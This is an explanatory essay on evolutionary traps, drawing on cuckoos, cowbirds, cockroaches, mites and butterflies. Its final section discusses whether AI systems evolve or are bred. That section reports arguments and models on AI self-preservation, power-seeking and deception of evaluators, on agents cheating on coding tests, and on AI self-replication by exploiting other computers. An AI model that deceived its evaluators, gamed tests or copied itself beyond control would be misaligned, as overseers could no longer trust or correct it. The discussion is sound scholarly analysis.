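Reed warblers that reject a slightly odd egg will feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like their own young. In 1993, Lotem proposed that learning, which works well for recognizing eggs, would be disastrous for recognizing chicks. Suppose a warbler learned what its chicks look like from its first brood and rejected any that looked different later. If its first brood was a lone cuckoo, it would reject all its own young from then on.

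The cost can be worked out in a simplified case. Suppose that an untouched brood produces four young, that cuckoos use a fraction *q* of nests, and that a host which abandons a cuckoo chick gains *R* young on average by trying again. A host that accepts every chick raises 4(1 − *q*) young per brood on average. A host that learns from its first brood has a chance 1 − *q* of learning correctly, and then averages 4(1 − *q*) + *qR* in each later brood. If it learns wrongly, it raises none. The average advantage of learning, per later brood, is therefore

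(1 − *q*)(4(1 − *q*) + *qR*) − 4(1 − *q*) = *q*(1 − *q*)(*R* − 4).

This is positive only if *R* is greater than 4. Abandoning a cuckoo that has already killed the parents' own chicks only frees the parents to try again, and a second attempt is unlikely to produce more than a full brood. Learning would then do worse than accepting every chick, no matter how common cuckoos were.

The result changes if the parasite grows up alongside the hosts' chicks. An unlucky bird then learns to accept both kinds of chick, so it does no worse than a bird that accepts everything, while a lucky one can reject parasites later. This may explain why the young of parasitic *Vidua* finches, which share the nest with the hosts' chicks, have mouth patterns that closely match those of their nestmates. A cuckoo that has removed the other chicks has less need to resemble them.

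Defences against cuckoo eggs may also weaken selection for recognising cuckoo chicks. If cuckoos laid in 6% of nests and hosts threw out two thirds of the eggs, only 2% of nests would contain a cuckoo chick. Feeney and colleagues note that, in theory, adaptations at one stage of nesting can affect what evolves at others.

Some hosts do reject chicks. *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection* (Langmore, Hunt and Kilner, 2003) reports that superb fairy-wrens in Australia abandoned 40% of nests with a lone Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick and all nests with a lone shining bronze-cuckoo chick, but never their own broods. Since the wrens treated the two cuckoos differently, they couldn't simply have been abandoning any lone chick.

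*Thicker eggshells are not predicted by host egg ejection behaviour* reports that these fairy-wrens reject only about 11% of unfamiliar model eggs, so more cuckoos reach the chick stage, where a defence is still useful. Lotem's argument rules out only one particular way of learning, and a host that recognised its young by some other means would not run the same risk. The fairy-wrens show that a better variant can exist even where theory makes it seem unlikely.

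Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos specialise in fairy-wrens, while shining bronze-cuckoos use them only occasionally. Fairy-wrens were much less likely to reject the specialist's chicks. Langmore and colleagues suggest that bronze-cuckoo chicks have evolved to resemble host chicks in response to rejection by hosts. *The coevolutionary arms race between Horsfield's Bronze-Cuckoos and Superb Fairy-wrens* (2010) reaches the same conclusion after reviewing observations and experiments.

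Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chicks can also adjust their begging calls within a few weeks. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* describes how newly hatched chicks in fairy-wren nests beg with calls like those of young wrens. When researchers moved some of them to buff-rumped thornbill nests, the chicks gradually changed the length and pitch range of their calls until the calls closely resembled those of young thornbills. A host population that evolved to reject one kind of call might therefore gain little, because the chick can learn another before it leaves the nest.

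### Parasites that punish resistance

In 1979, Amotz Zahavi proposed that parasites might make hosts accept their eggs by destroying the nests of those that refused. Biologists call this the mafia hypothesis. It can work only if hosts can raise some of their own young alongside the parasite. Hosts of the common cuckoo lose their whole brood when they accept its egg, so complying would save none of their young.

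In 1995, Manuel Soler and colleagues reported the first experimental evidence, from magpies that host great spotted cuckoos in Spain. According to the National Wildlife Federation's *Bullies of the Bird World*, predators destroyed most of the experimental nests. This astonished Soler because the team had never seen the cuckoos prey on nests. Researchers looked for similar behaviour in great spotted cuckoos in Israel and common cuckoos in Japan but didn't find it.

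In *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance*, Hoover and Robinson (2007) ran a more controlled test in Illinois with prothonotary warblers, which accept cowbird eggs. They put nest boxes on greased poles to keep other predators out. They removed cowbird eggs from some nests, left them in others, and controlled whether cowbirds could get in.

| Cowbird egg | Cowbird access | Nests | Share destroyed |
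|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Always open | 46 | 56% |
| None laid | Always open | 72 | 20% |
| Left in place | Always open | 32 | 6% |
| Removed | Closed afterwards | 16 | 0% |
| None laid | Never open | 16 | 0% |

The nests with closed entrances are strong evidence that cowbirds were responsible, and that removing the egg didn't by itself make the warblers give up. Cowbirds may also destroy nests they haven't laid in, so that the hosts nest again and the cowbirds get another chance to lay. This behaviour, called farming, could account for the 20% figure but not for the much higher rate after egg removal. Cowbirds then laid in 85% of the replacement nests, compared with 36% of other nests at the time.

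When researchers removed a cowbird egg from nests that cowbirds could still reach, those nests produced 60% fewer warblers than nests where the egg remained. If retaliation destroys 56% of resisting hosts' nests, resistance benefits a host only if those that escape retaliation raise at least 2.3 times as many young as those that accept the egg, not counting young from a second nesting attempt. Selection could then favour warblers that accept cowbird eggs, even if some could recognise them.

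The experiment doesn't show that selection has had this effect. Hoover and Robinson removed the cowbird eggs themselves, so they had no resisting warblers whose descendants they could count. They manipulated only one nesting attempt per pair and didn't measure how many young each pair raised over a season or a lifetime. They also point out that nest boxes may be unusually easy for cowbirds to find and watch.

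Later evidence from another host, the dark-eyed junco, is less favourable. Turner, Hauber and Reichard (2022), in *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis*, used records from Virginia, where researchers had removed cowbird eggs from 116 junco nests and left them in 46. Nests were more likely to produce young juncos when the cowbird egg was removed, the opposite of what would be expected if cowbirds retaliated. Only 5 of the 46 nests that kept a cowbird egg produced any juncos, so juncos would have had little reason to accept the egg.

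The junco evidence is also inconclusive, because the researchers removed cowbird eggs when the opportunity arose and had no comparison group from which they took junco eggs. Cowbirds arrived in the area only in the 1960s, so retaliation may not have had time to evolve there. Turner and colleagues suggest that retaliation may occur only in some places or among some cowbirds. Results from the Spanish magpies are also mixed. *Great spotted cuckoo nestlings have no antipredatory effect* reports no retaliation after researchers replaced cuckoo hatchlings with young magpies, though they had designed that experiment to study feeding and growth.

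Retaliation also has to benefit the retaliating parasite. In the model in *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites*, it does so only if hosts learn from their encounters with parasites and change their behaviour. Even then, the number of retaliating parasites keeps rising and falling. *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance* adds parasites that farm, and finds that hosts still evolve to accept some parasitism. Cycles in that model tend to occur only when rejecting an egg harms the host less than raising the parasite. Otherwise, hosts end up accepting every egg. Biologists disagree about whether such cycles occur in real populations.

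## Populations watched as they adapted

Biologists compared town and country ermine moths only after decades of town lighting, so they had to infer how the difference between them arose. For a few other species, biologists have followed the response to a new lure or food over many generations, or know roughly when the lure appeared. German cockroaches evolved to refuse a poisoned lure. Spider mites kept a preference that became harmful, and a butterfly population died out after adapting very well to a new plant.

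### Cockroaches that find glucose bitter

In the mid-1980s, pest controllers began to rely on poisoned baits against German cockroaches. The baits combined an insecticide with food that cockroaches like, typically corn syrup, which contains glucose and fructose. In 1989, researchers in Florida collected cockroaches that avoided the bait. The insecticide could still kill them, but they refused to eat glucose. *Glucose aversion* (Wada-Katsumata and Schal, 2024) reviews later research on them. Silverman and Bieman showed in 1993 that the cockroaches inherited the aversion rather than learning it.

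Twenty years later, Wada-Katsumata, Silverman and Schal (2013), in *Changes in Taste Neurons Support the Emergence of an Adaptive Behavior*, explained how the aversion works. They recorded signals from the taste neurons in tiny hairs on the cockroach's mouthparts. One neuron in each hair responds to sugars and prompts the cockroach to eat, while another responds to bitter substances such as caffeine and prompts it to stop. In ordinary cockroaches, glucose activates the sugar neuron but not the bitter one. In averse cockroaches, it also activates the bitter neuron, which weakens the response of the sugar neuron.

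The change is very specific, since averse cockroaches still like fructose and still reject caffeine. Adding glucose to fructose made ordinary cockroaches keener to eat it and averse ones less keen. Injecting glucose into averse cockroaches did them no harm, so it isn't poisonous to them. Their bitter neuron may have gained an altered receptor that detects glucose, or it may be producing the receptor normally found in the sugar neuron. Tests with chemical relatives of glucose slightly favour an altered receptor, because one relative activates the bitter neuron in averse cockroaches but neither neuron in ordinary ones.

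A single major gene seems to control the aversion. One copy of the averse version is enough to make a cockroach reject glucose, and two copies make it about ten times as sensitive. Because one copy is enough, even a rare variant protects its carriers immediately, which helps the trait spread. If the trait required two copies, most carriers of a rare variant would still eat the bait.

Bait can select very strongly for glucose aversion. *Changes in the Peripheral Chemosensory System Drive Adaptive Shifts in Food Preferences* (Wada-Katsumata, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) describes a mixed population in which five days of glucose bait killed mainly ordinary cockroaches. Suppose that in each generation bait kills 90% of ordinary cockroaches before they breed and no glucose-averse ones, and that the two types breed separately. Averse cockroaches would then rise from 0.5% of the population to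 83% in three generations.

Wild populations have changed much less. The 2013 study tested cockroaches from 19 populations, most collected in 2009 and 2010, and found averse individuals in seven. Their share ranged from 0.5% in a population from Moscow to 30% in one from Puerto Rico. Wada-Katsumata and Schal say it is unknown whether the aversion ever becomes universal in buildings where people use baits normally.

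There is good evidence that baits favoured the trait. In 1994, Silverman and Ross found that cockroaches tended to avoid bait if they came from places with a history of baiting, but not otherwise. They suggested that the aversion might have evolved much earlier, as a defence against plant poisons that contain glucose. A few averse cockroaches may therefore have existed before anyone sold bait, so selection could have favoured them without a new mutation.

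#### The price of the defence

Glucose without poison is a useful food, so glucose-averse cockroaches should do worse in buildings without bait. Jensen, Wada-Katsumata and colleagues tested this in 48 caged populations in *Persistence of a sugar-rejecting cockroach genotype under various dietary regimes* (2017). Each population began with ten averse and ten ordinary adults and received one of four diets without poison. If neither type had an advantage, a quarter of the cockroaches in later generations should have had two ordinary copies of the gene and accepted glucose.

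After six months, more than a quarter of the animals accepted glucose in cages where all the food contained 20% glucose. After a year, more than a quarter accepted it on every diet, including those with almost no glucose. In a separate test, glucose-averse young that had only glucose-rich food developed more slowly and were more likely to die.

Some of the ordinary type's advantage may have had other causes. Its strain had lived in laboratories for more than 60 years and may have been better suited to cages. By 2020, researchers had selected the averse strain with poisoned bait for about 150 generations, according to *Gustatory polymorphism mediates a new adaptive courtship strategy*.

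The evidence that aversion interferes with mating is stronger. A male German cockroach attracts a female with a sugary secretion on his back, and she must feed on it for several seconds for them to mate. Wada-Katsumata, Hatano and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid evolution of an adaptive taste polymorphism disrupts courtship behavior*, found that the female's saliva quickly breaks the sugars down into glucose. Glucose-averse females therefore tend to stop feeding too soon. About half of them mated when paired with an ordinary male, compared with more than 70% of ordinary females.

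When the researchers added fructose to the males' secretion, averse females fed for longer and mated more often. The researchers also crossed the two strains to even out their other genetic differences. Among the offspring, females that were highly sensitive to glucose still mated less often with ordinary males, which links the problem to the aversion itself.

Males of the averse strain have partly solved this problem. Their secretion contains less glucose and maltose, and more maltotriose, a sugar that saliva breaks down more slowly. They also begin mating sooner, before the female loses interest. The disadvantage of a new defence may therefore shrink as other traits adapt to it.

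#### When the bait changed

Bait makers responded to the aversion by changing their recipes, at considerable expense, but the aversion still protected cockroaches from some of the new baits. Sucrose and maltose, for example, taste sweet to averse cockroaches at first, but saliva soon releases glucose from them, and the cockroaches stop eating. If the defence had been useless against the new baits, the fourth condition for removal, that selection outpaces change in the environment, might have failed.

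Glucose-averse cockroaches that taste glucose in food smelling of chocolate or vanilla learn to avoid that smell, and do so for at least three days. They might therefore avoid a bait with the same smell even if it contained no glucose. Averse young also refuse to eat the poisonous droppings of adults that have fed on glucose bait.

Glucose aversion doesn't protect cockroaches completely. A cockroach that takes a few mouthfuls before the bait turns bitter gets a small dose of poison, which may favour the evolution of resistance to the insecticide itself. The aversion also doesn't protect against fructose baits. A population from Cincinnati avoided fructose as well, so it must have had some additional defence.

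*Exploring and Mitigating Insecticide Resistance in Urban Pests with New Synergists* describes bait avoidance as common among urban pests and gives houseflies as an example besides cockroaches. Escape can also take much longer. Red-legged frogs took 70 years to evolve to avoid an introduced bullfrog that harmed their tadpoles, according to Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing (2017) in *Trojan Females and Judas Goats*.

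### Spider mites that kept choosing cucumber

Mortier and Bonte (2020), in *Trapped by habitat choice*, tried to change an animal's preference by selecting for it directly. They used the two-spotted spider mite, a greenhouse pest that grows from egg to adult in about two weeks. Their mites came from a stock kept on tomato plants, but most preferred cucumber when they had a choice.

In each round, the researchers put 100 female mites on a small piece of film where a tomato leaf met a cucumber leaf. After 24 hours they recorded which plant each mite was on and bred only from those on the target plant. The target was always tomato in one treatment, always cucumber in another, and alternated between the two in the third. Each treatment had four separate populations and lasted ten generations. All the offspring grew up on tomato, whichever plant their mothers had chosen.

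Mortier and Bonte expected the first two treatments to push preferences in opposite directions, but they found no clear change in any treatment. Most mites kept choosing cucumber.

Breeders predict how a population will respond to selection with the formula

*R* = *h*²*S*.

Here *S* is the difference between the chosen parents and their generation's average, *R* is the resulting change in the next generation, and *h*² is heritability, as in Holt and Gomulkiewicz's model. In the tomato treatment, a female found on cucumber left no offspring, yet *R* was close to zero.

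Mortier and Bonte think the mites probably varied too little in their inherited preferences. Earlier selection might have given them all the same preference, or small populations might have lost rare variants by chance. This is plausible, but they did not measure heritability. Selection was also somewhat weaker than it appears, because they tested only females and so didn't select fathers by preference, and because a mite's location after 24 hours is an imperfect guide to what it prefers. A small inherited difference might have taken more than ten generations to show.

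Experience did affect the mites' choices, as those that grew up on tomato chose it more often than those that grew up on cucumber. A trap that depends on this kind of experience should fade by itself, for the same reason that early experience made traps less harmful in the simulations by Hale and colleagues. Experience does not correct an inherited preference for the worse habitat in this way.

The preference stayed the same, but how well the mites did on each plant changed. At the start, females raised similar numbers of young on both plants. By the end, they did worse on cucumber than on tomato. This also happened in the stock population, which had not been selected for any choice, so the selection treatments can't have been the cause. Mortier and Bonte suspect that the mites lost some of their ability to live on cucumber by chance, but kept their ability to live on tomato because they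 lived on it constantly.

The preference for cucumber had become a trap, although neither plant had changed. The evidence that it became one is limited, because the researchers tested the offspring of only eight females at the start and could have missed a small difference between the plants. The evidence that the mites preferred the worse plant at the end is stronger.

The experiment doesn't show how long the trap would last in a greenhouse. The mites spent only a day on the plant they chose before returning to tomato, so choosing cucumber never reduced the number of young they could raise. Their success depended instead on the researchers' rule, which in the cucumber treatment rewarded the choice that would have been harmful in a greenhouse.

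### Butterflies that adapted to a pasture weed

Edith's checkerspot is a butterfly of western North America that produces one generation a year. In *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to exotic resource*, Singer and Parmesan (2018) describe how an isolated population at Schneider's Meadow in Nevada adapted to a new plant and then died out. Robertson and Blumstein cited this population as an example of extinction caused by a trap.

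The butterflies originally laid their eggs on *Collinsia parviflora*, a small native plant that withers early in the summer. A female that feeds for longer as a caterpillar can lay more eggs, but she lays them later, and more of her young starve when the plant dies. Cattle ranching brought in *Plantago lanceolata*, a European plantain that stays green all season. Caterpillars grew about 18% more slowly on plantain, but they had time to finish feeding.

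The researchers put eggs or newly hatched caterpillars on both plants in four different years and recorded how many groups survived.

| Year | Groups surviving on *Collinsia* | Groups surviving on plantain |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 33% | 70% |
| 1982 | 17% | 55% |
| 1985 | 62% | 84% |
| 1986 | 29% | 80% |

The 1985 figures cover only the first ten days after hatching, so they are higher than the others. Caterpillars from a nearby population that had never encountered plantain survived on it as well as local ones, so the butterflies didn't need to evolve before they could benefit from it.

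#### How the preference spread

In nearby populations without plantain, no female preferred it to *Collinsia*, though about a fifth accepted both equally. At Schneider's Meadow, about 7% of females preferred plantain in 1982 and about half did by 1990. In 2005 and 2007, every female the researchers tested preferred it.

The change was genetic. The researchers estimated the heritability of the preference at 0.9. They also took offspring of butterflies caught in 1983 and 1990 and raised both groups on *Collinsia* in the laboratory. The 1990 offspring still had a stronger preference for plantain.

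The earlier arithmetic fits this history well. If there were two inherited types, a rise from 7% to 50% in eight generations would mean that females that preferred plantain left about 38% more offspring than the others. At that rate, they would have reached 99% of the population around 2004.

Selection was working as it should, because the preference that spread was the one that produced more surviving young. Singer and Parmesan point out that this doesn't fit the usual definition of an evolutionary trap, in which the animal prefers something harmful from the start. Here the new plant was better than the old one for more than twenty years. In 2002, the researchers estimated that the meadow had 1,579 groups of caterpillars, only three of them on *Collinsia*.

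#### When the cattle left

Grazing stopped in late 2005, after the owner died and the meadow was sold. Grass grew up around the plantains, and by March 2007 it had surrounded 96% of them. These butterflies need warmth. The researchers later measured temperatures where females lay their eggs, and exposed plantains were 13.4°C warmer than the air, while those in grass were only 6.0°C warmer. Grass also made the plants harder for butterflies and caterpillars to find.

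In 2007 the researchers found 38 groups of eggs or caterpillars, all on plantain. They found no butterflies, caterpillars or eggs in 2008, 2009, 2010 or 2012. By 2008 the grass had thinned out again and most plantains were back in the sun, but one or two bad years had already wiped out the population.

Singer and Parmesan attribute the extinction to cooling, partly because other butterflies have declined when vegetation grew too thick. They had no second meadow to compare where grazing continued, so they can't rule out another cause, but the timing makes the loss of grazing a convincing explanation. In 1993 they had warned that human land use could change faster than the butterflies could adapt.

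The population would probably have survived if some butterflies had still been laying eggs on *Collinsia*. It grew mainly in dry sagebrush at the edge of the meadow, and grass had surrounded only about a tenth of the plants there in 2007. The caterpillars would have had warm places to feed while the plantains were overgrown.

Selection worked against this kind of insurance while the cattle stayed. In 1982, about 24% of individuals survived to the second caterpillar stage on plantain, compared with 4% on *Collinsia*. A female that laid a tenth of her eggs on *Collinsia* would have had 22 survivors per hundred eggs instead of 24. If these figures had held every year until 2005, she would have had only about 14% as many descendants by then as a female that used only plantain. The insurance would have become valuable when grazing stopped, but by then there were probably no females left that laid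 some of their eggs on *Collinsia*.

The old diet, *Collinsia*, was also risky. After a severe freeze in January 1988, the researchers found only four groups of eggs or caterpillars in 20,000 square metres, all in a small sheltered area without *Collinsia*. A population that depended on *Collinsia* alone might have died out then. Singer and Parmesan can't be sure, because the survivors may have grown up on *Collinsia* elsewhere and moved there for nectar. The safest population would have used both plants.

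Butterflies returned to the meadow in 2013 and 2014, possibly from a population almost 38 kilometres away that had grown after a fire. All nine groups of caterpillars researchers found in 2014 were on *Collinsia*. Plantain still grows there, so the same process could begin again.

#### A population that kept its old host

Other checkerspot populations, at Rabbit Meadow in California, had a less drastic outcome. *Butterflies embrace maladaptation and raise fitness in colonizing novel host* (Singer and Parmesan, 2019) reports that these butterflies mainly used *Pedicularis*, a long-lived plant that depends on tree roots. From about 1967, loggers cut clearings in the forest, which killed the *Pedicularis* there. Fires after the logging fertilised the soil, so another species of *Collinsia* lived longer in the clearings and became a better food than *Pedicularis*.

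Butterflies colonised the clearings and evolved a preference for *Collinsia*. Their numbers grew rapidly even though they still had six traits suited to *Pedicularis*, including how they chose individual plants. After about twenty years, the populations in the clearings disappeared. But butterflies in the uncut forest had continued to use *Pedicularis*, so the species survived in the area and went back to its old diet.

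*Collinsia* was still a usable host when the butterflies abandoned it. In a later experiment, Singer and Parmesan brought in butterflies from a population adapted to *Collinsia* and had them lay eggs in the clearings. These eggs would have survived better than those local butterflies laid on either plant. Local females that laid on *Collinsia* tended to choose plants that were already withering. The local population lacked a better variant that existed elsewhere in the species.

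### Which conditions failed

The table compares the three main cases on the five conditions for removal. For the butterflies, the flaw is complete dependence on plantain.

| Condition | Cockroaches and glucose bait | Mites and cucumber | Butterflies and plantain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better variants exist | Yes | Apparently not | Yes at first, but probably not by 2005 |
| Flaw is inherited and separable | Yes, though the defence interferes with mating | Unknown | Strongly inherited; some females once accepted both plants |
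| Flaw is a disadvantage under the selection criterion | Yes, where there is bait | Yes in the tomato treatment, no in the cucumber treatment | No, until grazing stopped |
| Selection outpaces change | Partly, because the defence also works against some new baits | The plants stayed the same, but the mites changed | No |
| Population survives | Yes | Yes, in the laboratory | No |

The cockroaches come closest to supporting the elimination argument, but they don't show a permanent improvement. Their aversion to glucose is an advantage only while people use bait that contains it. If baiting stopped, selection would favour cockroaches that like glucose, and the population would become easier to poison again.

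The mites and the butterflies failed to escape for nearly opposite reasons. Mites under strong selection did not change, probably because they had little inherited variation in preference. The butterflies had plenty of variation and changed quickly, but that used up the variation they would later need. Strong selection can therefore leave a population more vulnerable to the next environmental change, even when each generation is better adapted than the last.

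These cases can't show how common each outcome is. Biologists chose to study them because the animals were pests, easy to breed or already changing. Populations that died out before anyone counted them are missing from the record.

### Designing traps that animals can't escape

Unlike conservationists, pest controllers want the trap to work and the population to collapse. Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing suggest several ways to prevent animals from escaping the trap by evolving or learning, most of which violate one of the conditions for removal.

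One way to keep animals from adapting to a trap is to exploit behaviour closely tied to survival or reproduction. Such traits tend to have little genetic variation, so a variant that avoids the trap is less likely to exist. Designers can also combine several cues in one trap, so that an animal that stops responding to one will still respond to the others. Alternating the cues over time or between places prevents selection from pushing steadily in one direction. A very attractive trap that covers much of the species' range may wipe out the population before it can adapt.

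Manufacturers of early cockroach baits didn't follow most of this advice. They relied heavily on glucose for years, and some cockroaches already had, or soon acquired, a variant that made them reject it. Adding fructose didn't help, because glucose tasted bitter to these cockroaches and the bitterness overrode the sweetness of the fructose. A second cue is therefore useful only if the animal still responds to it after rejecting the first.

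Robertson and colleagues also describe a trap that worked, in a campaign to remove more than 230,000 feral goats from three Galápagos islands. Hunters on the ground and in the air killed about 99% of them, but the last few were very hard to find. The team then released radio-collared females. These "Judas goats" sought out other goats and led hunters to them. Later the team sterilised some of them and gave them hormones that kept them in heat, which attracted the remaining males.

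This trap was difficult to escape because it relied on the goats' need for company and mates. A goat that avoided all others might have survived, but it would have had no offspring. The campaign was also too quick for much evolution, and it left no survivors to breed. The campaign isn't a pure test of trap design, however, because ordinary hunting had killed most of the goats.

Other deliberate traps leave more room for adaptation. Farmers can surround maize with plants whose smell attracts stem-boring moths but on which the caterpillars can't grow. If some moths preferred maize, they would leave more offspring, and the preference for the decoy should weaken. Some insects have instead become better at living on a harmful plant. Robertson and colleagues cite a North American butterfly, *Pieris oleracea*, that was attracted to garlic mustard, an introduced plant on which its caterpillars did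 poorly. Where garlic mustard was more common than the native food plants, the caterpillars came to do better on it.

Mortier and Bonte propose a trap more like the one at Schneider's Meadow. A grower could introduce a plant that is better for the pest than the crop is, wait until the pest prefers it, and then try to exterminate the pest there. Any survivors might have too little variation left to regain their preference for the crop. Nobody has yet shown that this works in a field, and the plant would give the pest better food until the extermination.

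## Whether AI systems evolve or are bred

Evidence from insects and birds may be a poor guide to what competition does to AI, because AI systems have developers who can anticipate a fault, rewrite the system and choose which version to release. The cockroach's distaste for glucose evolved without a designer, and the butterflies at Schneider's Meadow couldn't foresee that the cattle would leave. Wild animals, farm animals and software can all meet Lewontin's requirements for selection, so those requirements don't settle whether AI systems evolve or are bred. Researchers disagree mainly about who controls the copying of AI systems, and whether whoever controls it can see the traits that matter.

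### Competition and selfish traits

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in a 2023 paper that natural selection will favour AI systems over humans. In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) argues that natural selection produces selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development, so future AI agents will have selfish tendencies, which will weaken human control. He adds that self-preservation, deception and power-seeking all help an agent's information to spread.

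Selfishness in this sense requires no malice or awareness. Hendrycks's TIME article *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* gives the example of an AI that automates a task and leaves a person without a job. It also explains why competition might reward cheating. Most businesses follow the law, but where deceiving regulators is very profitable and hard to detect, a business that does so will probably outperform more principled rivals.

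Hendrycks describes cases where an agent gains by cheating and someone else bears the loss. This is almost the reverse of the elimination argument, in which the flawed agent bears the loss itself. Both arguments assume that competition strongly shapes which agents remain, so neither applies directly if people can steer the selection of AI systems towards whatever they want.

### Darwinian spaces and domestication

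The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that AI systems can meet Lewontin's requirements, but deny that selfishness follows. They use a framework from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith called "Darwinian space", in which each dimension is a feature that evolving populations can have to different degrees. One is how faithfully offspring copy their parents. Another is how far success depends on an individual's own qualities rather than luck. A third is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, meaning whether small changes to an individual usually make only small differences to its fitness.

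Some populations are clear cases of Darwinian evolution and others are marginal. Marginal cases include most computer viruses, which multiply without mutating, and empires, which grow at different rates but don't clearly reproduce. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is likely to differ from the clear cases in several ways.

| Feature | Clear cases of natural selection | AI development |
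|---|---|---|
| Source of change | Random mutation and recombination | Possibly copying errors, but also deliberate changes |
| Size of change | Mostly small steps | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | Also from competitors and older systems |
| Foresight | None | Engineers partly understand what a change will do |

These differences should make several of the conditions for removal easier to meet. Developers who find an exploitable flaw can try to build a better variant instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. They can borrow a competitor's fix and keep the rest of their system. A redesign might also separate a flaw from a useful trait when no small change could. But none of this helps unless the developers notice the flaw and want to remove it.

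Boudry and Friederich compare AI development with domestication. In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry explains that control over reproduction distinguishes domestication. Dog breeders usually kill a dog that attacks people, or at least stop it from breeding. Some breeders select for aggression towards other animals, so the result depends on what the breeder wants. Competition can be just as ruthless when only the gentlest dogs win. Boudry and Friederich think that a competitive market could likewise favour obedient AI, if that is what people choose. They do agree with Hendrycks that selection among very capable AI systems could be very dangerous if those systems "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

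However, a domesticated population can acquire traits that its breeders never chose. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder has an aim, from unconscious selection, in which traits accumulate without one. According to *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”*, Darwin found that unconscious selection had played a fundamental role in domestication, because natural selection inevitably continues in environments that people create.

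### The exchange over evolvable AI

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. The abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines this as AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. The paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment.

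Tierra is a small ecosystem of this kind, a simulated world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that such systems have produced parasites, deception and arms races without human oversight. Researchers kept these systems safely confined.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a more disputed case. This program picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think such methods are moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the tests, and that an agent's score on them largely determines whether it produces offspring. Boudry is right that people control the copying. But agents can sometimes cheat on coding tests, so a breeder who copies the highest scorers could unknowingly be breeding cheats.

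The three scientists also doubt that experience with farm animals is reassuring. They argue that people bred animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which didn't affect how easy the animals were to control. They think developers of evolvable AI will probably select for cognitive ability, which would narrow the gap in ability that lets humans stay in charge. Boudry counters that chess programs now far outplay grandmasters but have become no harder to control. This shows that greater skill need not bring a drive to dominate, but it is weaker evidence about agents that write code or use the internet, because a chess program has little opportunity to mislead the people evaluating it.

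Control over copying may also be spread among many people. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and users may select for traits that its developer tried to remove, such as the ability to evade filters. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see this as more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry compares it to how thousands of medieval people bred crops and dogs with no common plan, and suggests that varied tastes make it less likely that one dangerous type will take over. An AI that criminals select for its skill at attacks would be harmful but still bred. The elimination argument depends more on what these people reward than on whether they count as breeders.

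Boudry condensed these objections into a letter to *PNAS*, "Domesticated, not feral", and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in July. *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that breeding can go wrong even when humans control it. Evaluators will have to judge complex AI systems by their "phenotype", or outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to test for. AI systems could also gain leverage over people by deceiving them. The reply cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Müller and colleagues say this ability did not evolve but could allow evolution outside human control.

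Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that evaluators will probably see only outward behaviour, but points out that dog breeders worked that way for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That is a fair reply for traits that show up in everyday life, as a dog's bad temper usually does, but it is less reassuring for rare failures. An AI system that fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses has only about a 1% chance of failing during a test of 1,000 uses, but would fail about 100 times in ten million uses. Evaluators who compared it with a safe system would almost always see no difference, so the flaw's disadvantage *s* during testing would be close to zero.

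Boudry also denies that current language models deceive in the biological sense, because how well a deployed model fools people doesn't affect whether it propagates. But in the earlier essay Boudry said that deception seems to lower an AI's fitness, since companies retrain models that show it and select against it in later releases. If so, a model's future does depend on deception, or at least on whether the company detects it. Retraining that penalises only the deception people notice may leave the rest in place.

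Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful, but argue that regulators will find it hard to use until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system around a model, since a model that cannot evolve on its own might be part of a system that can.

### How breeders can select for deception

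Selfishness may not be the main danger. Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao argue this in the title of their 2026 article in *Philosophy of Science*, "Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous". *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) cites the article among several warnings that AI systems may begin to evolve in uncontrolled ways. In the paper's simulated market, one payment rule made agents much less accurate, although none was pursuing its own interest. Boudry and Friederich try to show that bred AI need not become selfish, but even if they are right, this kind of harm could still occur.

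*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) shows how selection can favour a harmful trait even if humans control all the copying. In its model, AI systems design their successors, and humans decide how much computing power each system's descendants get. If deceiving the evaluators raises a system's fitness above what its ability alone would give it, selection favours both ability and deception.

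Suppose, for example, that able systems earn 2 points and less able ones earn 1, and that deceiving the evaluators adds another point. Humans then copy each system in proportion to its points. The four types of system, able or less able and deceptive or not, start out equally common.

| Type of system | Points | Share at the start | After one round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less able, honest | 1 | 25% | 12.5% | Almost 0% |
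| Able, honest | 2 | 25% | 25% | 1.7% |
| Less able, deceptive | 2 | 25% | 25% | 1.7% |
| Able, deceptive | 3 | 25% | 37.5% | 96.6% |

The humans get the more able systems they wanted, but nearly all of these are deceptive. Harris uses a standard result called the Price equation, which separates the effects of selection from those of redesign:

change in a trait's average = Cov(*w*/*w̄*, *z*) + average change from parent to offspring.

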